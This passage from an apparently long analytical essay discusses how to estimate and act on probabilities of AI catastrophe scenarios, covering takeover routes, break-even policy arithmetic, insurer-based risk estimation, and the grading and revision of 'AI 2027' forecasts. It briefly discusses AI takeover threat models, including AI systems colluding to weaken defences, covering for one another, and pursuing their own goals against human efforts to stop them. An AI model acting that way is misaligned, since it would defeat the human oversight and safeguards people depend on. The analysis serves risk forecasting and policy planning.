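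The study's three routes are not a complete list. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than takeover, since an AI system could take control permanently and leave many people alive. The study is therefore most useful for its list of shared requirements, which people can monitor even if the AI uses a method that RAND didn't consider.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took a similar approach to the takeover story in "AI 2027". He considered biotechnology, hacking and persuasion in turn, and found each far from certain to work, partly because defences would improve too. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replies that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. It adds that AI systems would also build the defences, and all the best systems in this scenario are working together, so they could build the defences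 badly or not at all.

The reply about defences is much better than the reply about a better method. It identifies a common cause that would weaken every defence, and people can look for evidence of that cause, for instance by testing whether AI systems from different companies cover for one another. It also shows that Buterin would be right if there were several powerful AI systems that didn't cooperate against humans. The reply about a better method could be made about any list of routes, however long, and no test of a particular method would count against it.

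### When "there are other routes" is a good answer

The reply that other routes lead to the same outcome is sound when the argument never depended on the rejected route. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly give this reply about nanotechnology, because their book tells a story that doesn't involve it. The reply would be less convincing if they had proposed that story only after titotal's criticism persuaded everyone.

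A prediction can also be reasonable without naming any route. Someone who can't foresee a chess champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. That prediction rests on a long record of games in which both players start with the same pieces. There is no such record for AI takeover, and the AI would start with far less control over the physical world than its opponents. The AI might still find a way, but any estimate of that probability has to rest on evidence about the AI's abilities and the obstacles that all the routes share.

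The reply protects a claim from evidence when the total probability never changes. If somebody gives takeover a 30% probability, accepts that nanotechnology won't work and still says 30%, then either nanotechnology added almost nothing to the original estimate, in which case it should not have been the main example, or the estimate should fall. The easiest way to find out which is to ask for the total with and without nanotechnology before discussing the evidence.

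Sceptics can make the same mistake by responding to every failed safeguard with "there will be other defences", which also relies on an unlimited number of unnamed possibilities.

It helps to estimate the probability of unnamed routes separately. Suppose a forecaster gives five named routes a combined probability of 5% and all the unnamed ones 2%, then looks more closely and reduces the named routes to 1%. Many unnamed routes probably have similar weaknesses, so keeping them at 2% would be generous. Reducing them in the same proportion gives 0.4%, for a total of about 1.4%. A smaller reduction is reasonable if the named routes failed for unrelated reasons, but the forecaster should write those reasons down.

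## Using the estimate in policy and keeping score

After adding up the routes, the forecaster has a probability for the outcome, usually with a wide range around it. Someone in a government or company then has to decide what to do, and how much the number matters depends on why they are using the scenario.

### Forecasts, tests and searches

People use scenarios to forecast events, to test whether a plan would hold, and to look for risks that nobody has listed. A forecast always needs a probability, but the other two uses need one only when people have to decide which risks to work on or how to spend money. For example, a hospital can check whether its generators would last through a week-long blackout without knowing how likely the blackout is. If the fuel would run out after three days, the hospital needs at least a rough probability to decide whether more fuel is the best use of its money.

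The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for testing policies, from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The Centre chose them partly because they are varied and thought-provoking, so giving each a probability of 20% would be a mistake.

Some scenarios have more than one purpose. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story about superhuman AI in *AI 2027*, with "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They also compare the exercise to US military war games about Taiwan, and say that writing out the whole story made them notice questions they had missed. These aims conflict. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026), Eli Lifland explained that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if unlikely. Anyone who wants a probability from such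 a story should therefore remove the details that don't affect the outcome.

### Gaps in the forecasts themselves

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews how people predict the arrival of AGI. It defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

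Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are only partly independent, because the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence for earlier dates than it is for Sarma and colleagues, who treat them as independent.

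The review found several gaps in how AI progress is forecast and measured. Hardly any AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can check whether the forecasters' probabilities are right on average. AI systems often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years, and test questions leak into training data. Few outsiders check the influential models, and nobody outside AI companies can track AI's abilities continuously.

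Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Even with a single definition, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This is good advice about what to plan for, but calling a scenario plausible is already a rough judgement of its probability, and somebody still has to decide how much money to spend on each plan.

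The review also considers why officials have made so little use of forecasts. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts, which still require numbers but estimate how the chance would differ under particular policies.

### Pairing storytellers with insurers

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can list everything that could go wrong with advanced AI. This goes beyond what the economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty", in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities. People also tend to infer future risks only from past ones.

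In their proposal, one group writes detailed stories about catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risk, then estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again. Each round identifies some events that haven't happened and that nobody had imagined before.

The model for the losses comes from insurance. In its simplest form, it multiplies the expected number of events per year by the average loss per event to get the average yearly loss. Suppose underwriters estimate that one AI disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $200 billion, while another has a 2% chance and would cause a loss of $5 billion. The first adds $200 million to the average yearly loss and the second adds $100 million. Someone who relied only on past losses would count both as zero, because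 neither has happened.

A US programme already does something similar for terrorism. The government sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack on a named street corner, with the date, time and wind direction, and asks what they would have to pay. This covers only the easier half of the proposal, because the insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens but aren't asked how likely it is.

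The probability is harder to estimate because an attack at exactly that time and place will almost certainly never happen. Underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in causal detail, which should help with estimating damage and finding safeguards, but detail can also make an event seem more likely than it is. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which stops writers from defending their own stories. The underwriters still read the stories, so they should write down a probability for the broad class before reading them.

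### The case against numbers

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the events can't all be listed, and that reasoning with probabilities loses much of its meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. They are right that no list of detailed stories will be complete. But a forecaster can define an outcome by its size, such as "AI causes losses of over $1 trillion in one year". That either happens or it doesn't, whatever the cause, so the two possibilities form a complete list. The evidence for the probability estimate may still be very weak.

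Bareis and colleagues object that precise figures can make a guess look like expert knowledge, and the AGI surveys support this objection because the answers changed with the wording of the questions. The remedy is to give a range and the reasons for it. Calling an event "plausible" doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and one reader may take the word to mean 2% while another takes it to mean 40%.

A numerical forecast also leaves out the values people use to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still make different choices, because they weigh security and innovation differently. This is a good reason to keep the forecast separate from the decision, but not a reason to avoid forecasting.

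The best reply to all these objections is that people can't avoid acting on some probability. A government that refuses to pay for a safeguard is acting as if the danger were too unlikely to justify the cost, and simple arithmetic gives the probability below which that would be true.

### Deciding with a wide range

A measure breaks even when its yearly cost equals the loss it prevents on average:

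Break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a quarter. A quarter of $1 trillion is $250 billion, and $100 million is 0.04% of that. The measure is worth its cost if the disaster's annual probability is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. An annual probability of 0.04% amounts to about 2.9% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100.

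Now suppose the forecaster can say only that the annual probability is between 0.01% and 1%:

| Annual probability | Average loss prevented each year | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $25 million | −$75 million |
| 0.04% | $100 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | $250 million | $150 million |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

The decision is fairly easy despite the enormous range. If the true figure is either 0.01% or 1%, a chance of just over 3% that the higher one is right is enough to justify the measure's cost.

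The measure's effect deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. If it removes 1% of the risk instead of 25%, the break-even probability rises from 0.04% to 1%. Hidden costs, such as delays to useful products worth $1 billion a year, would raise the break-even probability from 0.04% to 0.44%.

The calculation treats all dollars as equal, although most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin. It also doesn't show that the measure is the best use of the money. Comparing the measure's net benefit with that of other measures addresses Nordmann's worry that concern about one danger leaves less for others.

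When the range does include the break-even point, it can be worth paying to narrow the range. For example, a measure with the same effect that costs $1 billion a year would have a break-even probability of 0.4%. If the annual probability of the disaster is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1%, the average is 0.525%, so buying the measure is better than doing nothing. But if the lower figure is right, the buyer wastes $875 million a year. Because there is an even chance of that, finding out which figure is right before buying would be worth about $440 million a year on average.

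### Several routes, and triggers for costly measures

When a measure reduces the risk from several routes to the same disaster, its benefit depends less on being right about any one of them. Suppose three routes have annual probabilities of 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02%. One measure halves the probability of the 0.05% route, which lowers the total by 0.025 percentage points. A second cuts all three by 30%, which lowers the total by 0.03 points. If the 0.05% route turns out to be impossible, the first measure has no benefit, while the second still lowers the total by 0.015 points.

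Secure computer systems and good incident reporting help against many routes to harm. Checking orders of synthetic genetic material helps only against biological routes, but forecasters expected that combining it with stronger safeguards on AI models would remove most of the epidemic risk that AI adds.

Governments can prepare costly measures in advance and use them only after an observable trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research. They also recommend matching the trigger to the policy. For example, safety rules should depend on what AI can do, while help for workers can depend on changes in the job market.

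A good trigger has a threshold, a judge and an action, all agreed beforehand. It also has to leave enough time to act. If a safeguard takes two years to build, a trigger that occurs six months before the danger is too late. The data can also be hard to get, because AI companies hold the best data on how much research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues note that no company wants to be the only one sharing it.

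An early link can trigger a policy response that makes a later link less likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, AI masters hacking before it masters biological weapons, so governments that respond to the hacking may already have rules in place when the biological danger arrives. A forecaster who expects this should lower the conditional probability of the later link.

### Why institutions misjudge technologies

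Organisations can distort even a sound estimate. Stanford researcher Herbert Lin studies one kind of distortion in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026). The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials had called revolutionary. It cancelled the programme in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and the gun needed more power than ships could easily supply. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, cost tens of billions of dollars and never deployed a weapon.

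Lin gives psychological, cultural and organisational explanations. One psychological explanation is that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. The cultural explanations include the US military's "can-do" spirit. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the missile shield was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to any problem. The organisational explanations include programme managers' incentive to exaggerate and the competition for money between the armed services.

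Lin also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the other side won't respond. In the early 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, believing that the Soviet Union could not soon do the same. The Soviets soon did, on larger missiles. A risk scenario contains the same mistake if only the attackers or only the defenders keep improving.

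These cases don't show how common excessive optimism is, because Lin chose technologies that people had oversold. In Kott and Perconti's broader sample, military forecasts scored 76% on average. Lin agrees that military technology has improved greatly over the long run, and argues that people expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term. For example, portable satellite navigation receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use in the 1991 Gulf War, but almost every military vehicle now depends on satellite navigation.

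To limit the damage, Lin recommends independent reviews, staged funding, and decision points at which a programme stops unless the technology has reached a stated level of maturity. The same methods would suit safeguards against AI risk, which can also be unproven technologies with enthusiastic supporters.

### Do people who warn of risk have similar incentives?

Some people who warn of disasters have reasons to overstate the danger. An organisation that exists to prevent a disaster may lose donors if the disaster looks unlikely, and a frightening forecast attracts more readers than a dull one. A programme manager's promise can eventually be tested, but someone who predicts a catastrophe that doesn't happen can say the warning prevented it. People who have given up a career for a cause may also find it hard to conclude that the danger is small.

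Incentives can also lead people to understate risks. AI companies and their investors can lose money if governments take a risk seriously, although a company may also benefit from describing its products as dangerously powerful. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true.

Readers can judge a forecaster better by past revisions than by motives. The *AI 2027* team moved its expected dates later during 2025, even though that made its story less urgent. In November 2026 the same people published an alarming forecast and a call to pause AI development in a single post. Readers who want to judge the forecast separately from the call can ask someone who takes no position on a pause to check it. Insurers have one advantage as judges, because they lose customers if they overestimate the risk and lose money if they underestimate it.

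### Scoring "AI 2027" and revising it

In the main story of *AI 2027*, an AI system matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence arrives in December. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers miss this distinction, but the most likely year can have a probability well below 50%.

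Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the early part of the story with events:

| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
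| Growth in computing power | Very fast | Mostly on pace |

They estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The story appeared in April 2025, 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, the same progress would take about 51 months, until mid-2029.

The score depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and had done well, which raised the plain average of all 15 to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the predictions within each subject first. A single score can also hide a poor result on one part of the scenario. The score for AI's help with research was very low, and one of the team explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the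 start.

One bad estimate can ruin an otherwise good forecast. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted a review of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's older model. According to the review, Cotra predicted AI spending and the price of computing fairly well, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold improvement, while 200% compounds to more than 240-fold.

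The team then revised its forecasts several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presented better ways to estimate that link but hardly changed the dates.

The forecasts changed a great deal in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

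Their main reason was a report by METR on progress at Anthropic. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Progress reached that speed five months earlier than in the story. In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

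A large revision is the right response to such a surprise. Its size depends partly on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused only 40% of it, the speed-up would be about 1.4. The public version of METR's report also leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the change.

The new evidence is about software research, so it shouldn't raise the probability of every link equally. One ending of *AI 2027* also requires physical production on a huge scale, because AI systems fill prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels by 2030, before killing nearly everyone.

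*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) provides a test for this link. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. Today's supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

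Suppose the scenario requires a billion robots a year by mid-2030. Starting from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027, production would have to double about every two and a half months. The fastest growth in their historical cases, US synthetic rubber in the Second World War, was a doubling about every five and a half months. But Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. A superintelligent AI might increase production much faster, or use other machines. The forecaster therefore needs a separate conditional estimate of how much such an AI would speed up manufacturing, and METR's figure is of little use in making it.

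A link-by-link revision in December 2026 might look like this:

| Link in the story | New evidence | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | A speed-up of about 1.7 times | Much more likely, and sooner |
| AI replaces the best researchers in 2027 | The team's new forecast | More likely |
| AI has goals of its own and people fail to stop it | No numerical score in the team's grading | Estimate separately |
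| Robots and factories spread by 2030 | Limits on gears and factory building | Little change from the software evidence |

The total should rise, but by less than the revision of the early links alone would suggest.

### A one-page template

The template below uses the invented blackout example, in which attackers use AI to take control of a country's electricity grid. The outcome is a nationwide blackout lasting more than a week by the end of 2036.

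| Link | Deadline | Probability given the links above | Source | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers control enough of the grid | End of 2036 | 0.2 | Colleague who hadn't read the story | Regulator's incident report |
| They cut the power nationwide | End of 2036 | 0.25 | Same colleague | Grid operator's records |
| Repairs take more than a week | End of 2036 | 0.2 | Same colleague | Grid operator's records |

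The rest of the page covers the total and the decision:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A forecast for a budget decision |
| This route | 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 5% |
| Other routes | Natural disaster 4%, equipment failure 1%, other attacks 0.5% |
| Total | 6.5% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year |
| Measure | Spare parts and repair drills for $50 million a year, which cut the chance of a $200 billion loss by a fifth on all routes |
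| Break-even | 0.125% a year, so the measure is worth buying |
| Trigger | An AI system takes control of a realistic copy of the grid's software in a public test |
| Action | Estimate the control link again within a month, and start installing manual controls |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, then every six months |
| Earlier estimates | Date, old figure, new figure and reason for each change |

If attackers never gain control of the grid, nobody can score the other two links. The forecaster should therefore add a few questions that will be settled before the next review, such as whether an AI system will pass the public test by then. Each review should keep the old estimates so that they can be scored.
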